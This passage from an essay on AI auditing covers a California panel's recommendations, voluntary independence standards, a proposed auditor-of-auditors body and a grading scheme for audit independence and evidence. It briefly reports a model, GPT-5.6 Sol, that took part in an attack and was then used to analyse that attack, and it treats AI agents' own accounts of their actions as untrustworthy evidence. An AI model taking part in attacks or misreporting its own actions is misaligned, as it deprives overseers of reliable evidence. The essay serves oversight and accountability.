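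In November a four-person panel appointed by Newsom recommended that California require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that wasn't independent or competent enough.

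Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wanted the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Hadfield, one of the people who proposed regulatory markets, was a member of the panel and so now supports at least considering whether to take the choice of auditor away from developers. METR's Rif Saurous had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Assignment would relieve much of that pressure if developers also had to give their assigned auditors access.

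The panel suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing. If developers still chose their auditors, the surcharge would slightly favour the cheapest ones, although an assessor like METR that charges nothing would presumably not pay it. These are only recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills to enact them until they return on December 7.

### Voluntary standards

Assessors can adopt stricter rules without waiting for a law. AEF-1, the standard that several follow, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Its disclosure rule helps readers look for the conflicts that lead to catering, and its 20-day guideline helps them see when a developer has rushed an evaluation. But a developer that dislikes AEF-1 can hire an assessor that hasn't adopted it.

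The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes broader rules that would require disclosure of financial relationships, impose a waiting period on people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and standardise contracts to prevent shopping. It also calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them. Some contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so they may gain from demand for audits. However, stricter independence rules would also restrict how those organisations could earn money.

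The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. Labelling each audit with its level would make it harder for a developer to pass off a brief test as a thorough investigation.

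It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Given the evidence from financial audits, this may be its most useful proposal, provided the new body can inspect the audits themselves and not only the auditors' written procedures. The full audit report would go to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a summary or redacted version. This would make it harder to hide a finding inside the company, but customers would still need to know how much the public version left out.

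Another possible safeguard is to limit how much of an assessor's income can come from one client. In the earlier example based on DeAngelo's argument, an assessor that gets 10% of its income from one developer does better by being honest if the chance of exposure is above 11%. But an assessor paid entirely by five developers gets at least 20% of its income from one of them, and would have to find at least half of its income elsewhere to meet a 10% limit. A strict limit would favour assessors with donors or other commercial work, and might exclude the specialists who know the most about advanced AI.

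### Grading independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes three grades for audits of AI agents, each from 0 to 3.

The first grade depends on who controls the auditor. A developer reviewing its own work gets 0, another team under the same management gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the developer gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the developer appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. An unpaid assessor invited by the developer would get less than 3, which seems right because the developer can stop inviting it.

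The second grade concerns the auditor's AI tools. If they share a model or other components with the system under audit, both may miss the same faults. Suppose a shared component makes every tool miss 30% of faults, and each tool independently misses 20% of the rest. One tool will miss 44% of faults and three together will miss about 31%, but adding more such tools will never bring the figure below 30%. A tool built on different components might catch some of the faults the others miss.

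The third grade reflects how hard the evidence is to falsify. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs that its provider controls get 1. Records that would reveal later tampering get 2, and the top grade requires protection against someone inventing the record.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. The Hugging Face investigation would score badly, because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. Any finding that depended on that analysis and that no person had checked would get 0. The 0 would be a fair warning about those findings, but the investigation still revealed a great deal that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private. Readers would learn more from all three grades than from the lowest one alone.

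Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumptions they chose, including that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family come from shared causes, so it isn't an estimate of how real audits perform. They also warn that a high grade for a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

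Publishing the control grade would help readers spot assessors that have a reason to cater to a developer. It would do little to prevent rating shopping, since a developer could hire several assessors with the same grade and show readers only the most favourable report.
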